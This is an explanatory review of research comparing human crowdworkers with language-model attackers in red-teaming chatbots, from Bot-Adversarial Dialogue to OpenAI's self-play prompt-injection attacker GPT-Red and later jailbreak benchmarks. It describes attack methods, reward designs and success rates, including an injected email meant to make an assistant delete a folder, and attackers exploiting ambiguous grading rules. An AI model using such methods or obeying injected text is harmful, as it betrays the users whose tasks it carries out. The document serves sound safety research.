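Unlike reading questions, whose answers other people can check, prompts to a chat assistant usually have no single right answer, and people often disagree about whether a reply was harmful. Between 2020 and 2022, two teams hired crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into offensive or harmful replies, and a third used a language model instead. The third team found that its machine-written questions did about as well as human-written ones. Its results support that, but the comparison put people at a disadvantage, and a 2025 comparison did so even more.

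### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

Earlier projects had people write offensive messages that a safety classifier would miss. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) instead told crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into unsafe replies. Each conversation had 14 turns. After every reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and estimated how much of the population would find it unsafe (almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half). Three other people then checked the labels.

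The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. Since the two sides took turns, roughly a quarter of the bots' replies and about half of the workers' messages were offensive. The workers mostly used hate speech, personal attacks and offensive remarks that contained no swear words.

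Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train a classifier that checks each message in context. When it detects something unsafe, the chatbot gives a stock reply or changes the subject. In their tests, this setup worked better with their classifier than with existing safety classifiers.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger project at Anthropic. Its largest model had 52 billion parameters, compared with at most 2.7 billion for the bots in BAD. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, and told them to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers chose their own topics, and the researchers asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per attack.

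After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message to get a harmful reply, and it produced pairs of replies for training a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations and could finish at least ten conversations an hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Paying per set rewards speed, and some workers reused a single fill-in-the-blank request for insults many times.

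The workers made 38,961 attacks on four types of assistant, each in three sizes, without knowing which one they faced:

- a plain language model that had seen one example conversation;
- a model that had seen 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior;
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that the preference model rated most harmless;
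- a model that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

The 14 examples made no discernible difference. Rejection sampling made the assistant hardest to attack, although the assistant tended to resist attacks by being evasive. The assistants trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, and the largest matched rejection sampling. However, that trend appears only in the preference model's scores, which these assistants were trained to maximize. The workers' ratings show no clear trend with size.

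Both of the stronger assistants depended on human attacks, because the preference model had learned from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter assistant prompted with 14 examples. This is some evidence that training on crowdworkers' attacks can make an assistant harder for them to attack, even if some of the gain came from evasiveness.

On average, the workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but that figure depends heavily on who does the rating. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when ratings were reduced to success or failure. Without the attacker it rose to 0.55, so the attackers seem to have judged their own work a little differently.

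About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much more effective than others. Adjusting for individual skill didn't change the main results about the models, but the dataset still mostly reflects the ideas of those 50 people. For example, none of the attacks asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. In their own informal tests, the researchers also found successful role-play attacks that don't appear in the dataset.

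Other attacks were hard to evaluate. Some workers asked for dangerous technical information but may not have had the expertise to tell whether the answer was correct. Others got the assistant to give personal details such as addresses, at least some of which were invented.

Paying the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per attack and $4.40 per attack that the crowdworker who wrote it considered successful. According to Ganguli and colleagues, engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

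### Four ways for a model to write attacks

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the crowdworkers with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. The target was a chatbot that used the same model with instructions to be respectful and polite. In the main experiment, the attacker wrote an opening question, the chatbot replied, and a classifier decided whether the reply was offensive. The researchers tried four ways of producing questions:

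1. **Zero-shot generation.** Gopher continues a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Nothing in the prompt mentions offensive content.
2. **Few-shot generation.** The list already contains five zero-shot questions, and Gopher adds another. A program picks the five at random but strongly favors questions that drew offensive replies.
3. **Supervised learning.** Gopher trains on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies, then writes new ones.
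4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the third method writes questions, earns a reward that depends on the chatbot's reply, and adjusts its weights to earn more.

Let *r* be the classifier's probability that the reply to a question is offensive. Few-shot generation picks each question with probability proportional to e^(*r*/0.1), so a question with an *r* of 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with an *r* of 0.1.

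During reinforcement learning, the attacker's reward is −log(1 − *r*). The reward is 0.69 when *r* is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.99, so the attacker keeps gaining by making an offensive reply more certain. If the attacker's output isn't a question, the reward is −3.

An attacker with only this reward could end up repeating its single best question. To discourage that, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

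loss = (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + α × KL(*p*, *p*₀).

Here *p* is the attacker's probability distribution for the next word or word fragment, and *p*₀ is the starting model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) over the attacker's choices. If the starting model gives a word a 1% chance and the attacker raises it to 2%, scaling the other probabilities down evenly, the divergence is about 0.004. If the attacker raises it to 50% instead, the divergence is about 1.6. A smaller α reduces the penalty for such changes, and the researchers tried values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

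### Success against variety

The table compares 2,598 questions from each source. Self-BLEU measures how much wording each question shares with the most similar of 1,000 other questions from the same source, so a lower score means more variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
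| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

Whenever the attacking model's success rate rose, its questions became less varied. At the weakest penalty, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot often gave offensive answers when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. Tava's 2026 experiment had the same problem with a newer attacker.

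*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated these methods with GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, as the attacker. Its most successful version drew offensive replies 68.9% of the time and had the least variety, with a Self-BLEU of 59.5. The zero-shot version succeeded 1.7% of the time and had the most variety, with a Self-BLEU of 37.0.

The trade-off did not always hold. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 42.1% to 68.9% when the starting model had trained on few-shot questions, but only from 3.7% to 4.2% when it had trained on zero-shot questions, and variety increased in the zero-shot case. Reinforcement learning may need a reasonable number of early successes to raise the rate much.

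If writing and checking are both automatic, a developer can compensate for a language model's low success rate by generating more questions. Zero-shot generation produced 500,000 different questions, which drew 18,444 offensive replies. By comparison, about 13,600 of the attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers succeeded (35%), although the targets and standards were different. If the model keeps returning to one topic, such as invisibility, most of the additional questions will be about that topic too.

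Generating many questions also helps find rare failures that a program can recognize. Perez and colleagues searched the chatbot's replies to the 500,000 questions for sequences of 13 words copied from its training data, and found them in 1,709 replies, about one in 300. Crowdworkers would have had trouble noticing these, since they couldn't search the training data. With a different prompt, the attacker wrote 100,000 questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained a phone number. Some were real numbers that the chatbot gave in the wrong context, such as a hospital's number that it presented as its own.

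### How fair was the comparison with people?

Perez and colleagues conclude that their model-generated questions compare favorably with the human-written ones from BAD. Reinforcement learning with α at 0.4 produced questions that drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human ones but were slightly less varied. A smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, produced questions that were both more successful and more varied than the human ones. Using few-shot generation that favored successful examples even more strongly, it drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7.

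But the workers behind BAD wrote their questions for other chatbots. They were also planning for a 14-turn conversation, and the comparison used only their opening questions. Some of these were ordinary greetings, which presumably led up to an attack later on. When the paper had a language model attack the chatbot over several turns, offensive replies generally became more common as the conversation went on. The human success rate of 11.7% therefore probably understates what the same people could have done in a live conversation with this chatbot.

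The evaluation also favored the language model because the same classifier selected examples for few-shot generation, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and measured the final success rate. An attacker that trains against a classifier can learn to exploit its mistakes, while the BAD crowdworkers had never seen this one. The classifier's accuracy on BAD was 84.5%, so false positives could account for a good part of a success rate as low as 3.7%.

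The classifier also had a bias from its training data. People always spoke first in BAD and were offensive more often than the bots, so the classifier labeled the first speaker's messages offensive too often. Perez and colleagues corrected for this when they measured how offensive the questions were.

Their attacker also depended partly on people, since the classifier had learned from BAD's human labels. Crowdworkers therefore helped determine which machine-written questions counted as successes.

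The most convincing finding is that questions from crowdworkers and language models exposed different failures. About a quarter of the offensive replies to human-written questions followed an inoffensive question, compared with about two-thirds for few-shot generation with the large attacker. The human-written questions are therefore more useful for testing how a chatbot handles abusive users, and the generated ones for finding when it insults polite users.

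Perez and colleagues also list the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most likely to signal offensiveness, and 37 of them never appear in BAD. This is weaker evidence that the language model found new failures, because half a million questions are being compared with fewer than 6,000 conversations. The comparison also omits failures that appear only in BAD.

None of the three early studies compared people and machines on equal budgets. Perez and colleagues evaluated the same number of questions from each source, but the trained attackers relied on half a million earlier attempts and a training run on a very large model. Ganguli and colleagues left a direct comparison to future work.

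No one compared the severity of the replies either. The crowdworker projects collected graded ratings, but the success rate for model-written attacks counts every reply above a threshold equally, so calling the user an idiot counts as much as threatening them.

It is also unknown whether human-written or model-generated attacks are more useful for training. Both projects that collected human-written attacks used them to make chatbots safer, whereas Perez and colleagues only suggested ways to train on the failures they found. Comparing the two sources would require training copies of the same chatbot on equal amounts of each kind.

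### AutoRed: new machine prompts against old human ones

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger advantage for the language model. The attacker, Mistral Large 2, takes a short description of a person, such as an engineer or a pet owner, and writes a question from that person's point of view that is intended to lead indirectly to harmful information. The descriptions are meant to produce more variety than rewriting a fixed list of harmful requests.

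To decide which questions to keep, the researchers tried 50,000 on six fairly small models and scored each one by how many models gave a harmful reply. They then trained another model, the verifier, to predict this score from the question alone. The attacker rewrites low-scoring questions, and the verifier scores them again. Questions with a predicted score of 6 form AutoRed-Hard, and those with a predicted score of 5 form AutoRed-Medium.

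The researchers tested both sets on eight larger models, alongside four sets they class as human red teaming and several sets of jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2, an automated judge from Meta, classified each reply as harmful or not. The table shows the share of harmful replies for three of the eight models.

| Prompts | Number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | 820 | 81.8% | 43.5% | 83.8% |
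| AutoRed-Medium | 6,342 | 77.7% | 29.2% | 82.4% |
| StrongREJECT (human) | 313 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| BeaverTails (human) | 700 | 3.1% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| HarmfulQA (human) | 1,960 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| HarmfulQ (human) | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbroken | 187 | 30.5% | 2.7% | 43.9% |

These target models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about assistants in 2026. Even for 2024, the table doesn't show that machines were dozens of times better than people at attacking assistants.

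One reason is that the human-written sets were already public. Diao and colleagues point out that such datasets may end up in developers' training data. Developers can also train a model to refuse these requests or very similar ones, and a prompt that once worked may then fail. AutoRed's questions were new, so no model had trained on them. The questions' success rate would probably fall too if the researchers published them and developers trained on them.

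The model-written questions had also been strictly selected. In one test, the attacker wrote 100,000 questions, and the verifier gave only 373 of them a score of 5 or 6. Without the descriptions of people, the number was 26. The rest would be left out of the table. The human sets were not filtered this way against these models. A fairer test would run the same verifier over many human prompts and keep the best 0.4%, or let people revise their prompts after seeing a current model's replies.

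Many of the human prompts were also direct requests that made little attempt to get around a refusal. When asked whether a prompt might lead to a risky reply, all eight models recognized at least 99% of the StrongREJECT prompts. The paper lists Jailbroken, in the last row of the table, under automated methods, but describes it as using jailbreak techniques that people designed by hand. It succeeded about ten times as often against GPT-4o as the best of the four human sets. Much of the gap between "human" and "automated" prompts therefore seems to come from comparing plain requests with disguised ones.

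Finally, some of AutoRed's successful attacks may not have drawn harmful replies. DeepSeek-V2 classified only 7.8% of the AutoRed-Hard questions as risky. Diao and colleagues infer that the harmful intent is well hidden, but it may also be that many of the questions are legitimate. In one of their examples, a satellite engineer asks about overlooked security flaws in communication protocols, and GPT-4o recommends strong encryption. In another, a dog owner asks about home remedies that could replace antibiotics. The judge's verdicts matched those of three human experts fairly well on a sample of 200 items, with an F1 score of 0.83 for identifying harmful replies. It is therefore unlikely that most of the successes are false, but a substantial minority could be.

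This matters for training, because a model that learns to refuse legitimate questions becomes less useful. Diao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 AutoRed-Medium questions paired with refusals, plus 7,000 ordinary instructions. The success rate of AutoRed-Hard fell from 70.4% to 0.4%. On ReNeLLM, a set of jailbreaks from a different method, it fell from 44.6% to 19.4%, so the benefit extended beyond AutoRed's own style. On a third set, CodeChameleon, it rose from 2.6% to 3.7%.

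The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, fell only from 7.2 to 7.0, but the test isn't designed to show whether the model now refuses to discuss security with engineers. The experiment also did not include a comparable model trained on 2,000 human-written attacks, so it shows that model-generated questions can be useful for training, but not that they are more useful than human-written ones.

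## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning and self-play

The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 faced one chatbot that never changed, and its most successful version asked mostly about invisibility. One remedy is to train the defender at the same time, so that a trick stops earning rewards once the defender has learned to resist it. This is self-play, and the largest published example is a model from OpenAI that Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe. (Eric Wallace also led the 20-round experiment on ten passages.)

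OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that don't work. The research it announced, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), looked for attacks that were both varied and successful, partly by having a language model brainstorm the attacker's goals. By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). GPT-Red followed in July 2026.

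### One round of training

GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. As an illustration, suppose the defender is an assistant with access to a user's email, and the user has asked for a summary of today's messages. The attacker controls the body of one incoming message and wants the assistant to delete a folder. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker.
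2. The attacker typically sees the user's latest request and the original message, and writes a first version of its attack.
3. A tool inserts this version into the message, runs the defender and reports back. The report can include everything the defender did, the probabilities it gave to its words, and comments from automated judges.
4. The attacker revises its text and tries again until it is satisfied or runs out of time. It then submits one final version.
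5. Ordinary programs and language models check that the final version obeys the rules.
6. The defender resumes the task with the final version in place. Only this run counts, and the program discards the earlier trials.
7. Both models receive rewards and adjust their weights.

Steps 2 to 4 are model-in-the-loop collection with a language model in place of the crowdworker. The crowdworkers who wrote examples for Adversarial NLI also saw the target model's probabilities after each try, but they had at most ten tries per passage. GPT-Red can write a script that tests many variants at once.

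Wallace and colleagues tested whether an untrained attacker does better by revising its attempts than by making independent ones. The attacker had the same number of calls to the defender in both conditions, but could learn from the defender's earlier replies only when revising. Revising succeeded on more of the test items, and its advantage was larger when the attacker had more calls.

### Rewards and invalid attacks

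The attacker earns a reward when the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender has to resist the attack and finish the user's task. With rewards simplified to 0 and 1, a valid attack in the email example has three possible outcomes.

| What the assistant does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the folder | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the attack and summarizes the messages | 0 | 1 |
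| Ignores the attack but gives no summary | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters because a defender could otherwise become safe by refusing to read email. Training on refusals alone, as in the AutoRed experiment, does not guard against this.

GPT-Red also trained on some jailbreaks. For these, a rubric scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red learns to raise that score and the defender to lower it.

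The attacker gets no reward for an invalid attack. It may change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and the text may have to fit a length limit or a data format. It can't rewrite the defender's instructions, for example, since a real attacker usually couldn't. In the jailbreak rounds, the checks also reject a prompt that already contains the harmful material and only asks for a translation, because the translation would give the user no new information.

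After a qualitative review, Wallace and colleagues judged these checks highly effective. But their attackers also learned to exploit ambiguous rules. In one example, the defender's instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the automated grader counts the reply as a violation. Few people would call that a failure, so at least some of the attacker's successes are invalid for this comparison.

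### Many defenders and a very large training run

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders discourages this, especially if each is robust to something different, because no single trick works on all of them. In one test, researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker was exploiting weaknesses specific to each model.

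Training the defender alongside the attacker also improved the attacker. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat itself. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender.

A smaller experiment also compared defenders trained against three attackers: a language model that hadn't been trained to attack, the same kind of model with the test-and-revise tool, and a self-play attacker. The defenders trained by self-play became robust fastest and were the most robust in the end on held-out tests of direct prompt injection, where the attack comes in the user's own message. This is good evidence that a trained attacker produces better training data than a prompted one. No defender was trained on human attacks, so the experiment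 doesn't show how model-generated and human-written training data compare.

For the full run, OpenAI started the attacker from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a pool of past models up to and including GPT-5.5. The tasks came from OpenAI's ordinary training sets and covered web browsing, email and calendars, coding, and images. The researchers turned them into attack scenarios by letting the attacker edit something the defender would read. The run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI describes it as the largest documented safety training run.

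### What the human attackers did

The comparison with people uses scenarios from a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition in late 2025 with support from several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The prizes totaled $40,000. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

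The contestants attacked 13 models from nine developers, including GPT-5.1. The interface hid the models' names, so nobody could deliberately concentrate on GPT-5.1. That model was available only in the second of the two main waves and received fewer than about 9,000 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600.

The human attackers had more access than real-world attackers usually would. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew which action they had to cause, and could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They made about four attempts for every submission. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

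Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The human data also has limited variety. One person wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Similarly, about 50 crowdworkers wrote most of Anthropic's attacks in 2022.

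The attacks also varied widely in how well they transferred to other models. The 44 attacks in the competition's collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. Human attacks that beat a strong model are probably much more useful for training, but the 44 that beat Opus 4.5 made up under 2% of the 2,679 in the collection.

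### GPT-Red on the same scenarios

OpenAI built a replica of the competition, removed the human attacks, and had its models write new ones against GPT-5.1. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%.

It isn't clear what the 13% measures, because the paper describes the same comparison both as an average success rate and as success in more scenarios. It can't be the contestants' success rate per attempt, which never exceeded 8.5% for any model. It also doesn't look like the share of scenarios in which anybody succeeded. The stored collection contains 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any one scenario, so people must have beaten it in at least 13 scenarios, more than a third of the 37 in the two main waves. Across all 13 models, 12.8% of the attacks that people submitted for judging succeeded.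 OpenAI's figure may be an average of that kind, though the match could be a coincidence.

If the 13% is an average over submissions, it includes submissions from beginners and people who gave up early. It would be fairer to compare GPT-Red, which has already revised its attacks, with the best human attack in each scenario. On the numbers above, GPT-Red would probably still do better, but by much less than 84% to 13%.

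Access and attempts were not equal either:

- GPT-Red had a single target and could keep revising against it, while people divided their attempts among 13 models.
- Its training opponents were earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1 itself. The scenarios were new to it, but the family of targets was not.
- People usually had to hide the attack from the user as well. OpenAI's accounts don't make clear whether the replica kept this rule.

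The results for GPT-5.5 help separate the effect of seeing the defender's replies from the effect of training. When GPT-5.5 wrote one attack per scenario without seeing those replies, it did about as well as people. With the test-and-revise tool, it did much better than the human average, even without self-play training. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of calls to the defender, so self-play did add skill.

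GPT-5.1 was also not a very hard target by mid-2026. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-Red also worked outside the replica. After practicing on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, which included changing a price and canceling another customer's order. In a separate test of ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to make progress. Neither test included people.

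In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't universally better than people, who may come up with scenarios or classes of attack that it never produced. People could not use that ability in the comparison, because OpenAI fixed the scenarios, the goals and the place of the attack in advance.

In one small example, people also kept up with trained attackers in finding new classes of attack. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a novel class of direct prompt injection that imitates the defender's reasoning. Human contestants were using the same idea in indirect attacks in late 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues rank it first by success rate among the strategies they identified. It isn't clear whether GPT-Red or the contestants found it first.

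### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. Earlier models had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The results depend heavily on who wrote the test attacks and when.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Author of the attacks | Written against GPT-5.6? | Result |
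|---|---|---|---|
| Replica of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% succeeded |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red | No | GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| Stored attacks from the 2025 competition | People | No | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

The held-out tests are the most demanding. The researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset in each area, and all agentic coding data, out of training. Some of what GPT-5.6 learned therefore carries over to unfamiliar tasks, though nearly half of the attacks still worked on the hardest of these tests. Some of the remaining failures may come from noisy labels.

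The improvement was larger on direct prompt injections. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the attacks that imitate its reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and that its general abilities did not decline.

The perfect score on human attacks warrants more caution because people wrote those attacks for 2025 models, most of which ran without extended reasoning, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 at a high reasoning setting. Reasoning alone may make a model slightly more resistant. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed stored attacks on Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without it.

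More importantly, a stored attack can't respond to a new defense. A person attacking GPT-5.6 today would see the old trick fail and try something else. The third row of the table therefore shows that GPT-5.6 no longer makes the mistakes people found in older models, but it shows very little about the mistakes they would find in this one. The first row tests an adaptive attacker, but that attacker is the same model whose output GPT-5.6 trained on. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which a comparable crowd attacked GPT-5.6 with new prompt injections.

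It is also hard to say how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways, and OpenAI didn't release results for a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

### Tests from outside OpenAI

The best outside evidence comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes benchmark results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the UK and US government institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 broadly applicable attacks, according to the technology site TechFeed.

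| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% |

In Anthropic's test, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by less than one percentage point, whereas OpenAI's own exercise with GPT-Red as the attacker found clear gains with each release. Anthropic ran the test and helped build the benchmark, which might be a reason to discount the gap between the two companies. This is much less of a concern when comparing two OpenAI models, since Anthropic has no obvious stake in the result.

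The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than it learned to resist prompt injection in general. Models trained on word substitutions had the same limitation on human-written examples. But GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from a precursor, so the flat result concerns only the last and most expensive step and doesn't show that the earlier ones were useless. Different settings in the two tests could also explain some of the discrepancy.

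The level of risk is less disputed than the trend. The 3.1% success rate for a single attempt is close to the roughly 3.8% that The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports for GPT-Red's stronger injections. According to the article, a rate like this lets many attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. However, if each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time. The actual figure is 20%, so successful attacks probably cluster in certain scenarios.

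None of these percentages is the probability of a breach in a deployed product, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes about OpenAI's figures. OpenAI tested the model without the additional safeguards of a real product, so the model looks weaker than the complete system.

All of this evidence is about prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks, and images. For jailbreaks, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a separate automated search that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours, alongside human experts and outside testers.

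Gray Swan's competition could eventually provide the missing test of whether training on GPT-Red's attacks also protects against people who can adapt. It would do so if GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both took part and GPT-Red competed under the same rules. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models, and to run models with and without reasoning.

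## Skilled human attackers against automated methods

GPT-Red did far better than the average human attacker, but three earlier comparisons of people with automated methods reached conflicting results. In 2024, expert red teamers at Scale AI did much better than six automated methods. In 2025, the security company Dreadnode reported that people who automated their attacks succeeded more often than people who typed them by hand. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* found that a large group of people succeeded in every scenario compared, while an automated search succeeded in about two-thirds.

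### Scale AI: conversations against single messages

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four jailbreak defenses, all built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Two of them, RR and Cygnet, alter the model's internal activations to stop it producing harmful text. LAT applies adversarial training to those activations, and DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer. The attackers tried to get the models to comply with 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

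Most of the red teamers had tested at least three leading language models before their release. They worked in an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's weights or probabilities, and had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first person got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. A third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. An attack counted as successful only if the red teamer, a reviewer and GPT-4o all judged the reply harmful.

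Each automated attack was a single message. Two of the six methods used the model's weights, and the other four used only its outputs. Li and colleagues ran them with HarmBench's default settings and counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o and a human reviewer both judged that it was. They couldn't run them on Cygnet, which is closed, so they quoted its developers' figures.

| Defense | People | Best automated method | Any of the six methods |
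|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) |

The paper's main claim is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses with reported single-digit attack success rates under automated attack. This describes the results for LAT and Cygnet well. But people succeeded only about half the time against RR, and against DERTA the six automated methods combined came within 20 percentage points of the human success rate.

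Automated results also poorly predicted which defenses people would find hardest to break. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than RR did, but the red teamers broke it more often.

The number of turns is a more likely explanation for the gap than the judging, which probably doesn't explain it because it was stricter for people. GPT-4o discarded 6% to 12% of the human attacks that reviewers had already approved. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, so single messages succeeded against only about 6% of the 960 combinations of request and defense, similar to the best automated results against RR and LAT. This figure underestimates what people could do with one message, because nobody asked them to try.

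### How much the extra turns explain

An automated attacker can also benefit from a longer conversation. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. Extra turns give an attacker both more tries and more feedback, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

The back-and-forth of a conversation probably helped Scale AI's human attackers mainly by showing them what the model would accept. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) merged the attacker's messages from each successful Scale AI conversation into a single message. They tried three merged versions of each conversation on four ordinary models and kept the most harmful result. The merged attacks succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, up to 17.5 points more than the original conversations. Part of that improvement must come from having three tries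 instead of one, and these models had none of the four defenses. Still, the results show that once a person has worked out an attack, it can often succeed as a single message.

A proper test would run newer multi-turn methods on the same four defenses with the same checks. The closest substitute is *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which ran five such methods on 159 HarmBench requests. Its targets included Llama 3 8B without any of the added defenses.

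| How the researchers measured success | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each method's own judge, up to 50 exchanges | 52.2–93.1% | 24.1–81.1% |
| Three judges must agree, up to 50 exchanges | 25.2–59.5% | 12.0–37.7% |
| Three judges must agree, up to 10 exchanges | 18.9–45.9% | 7.6–25.2% |

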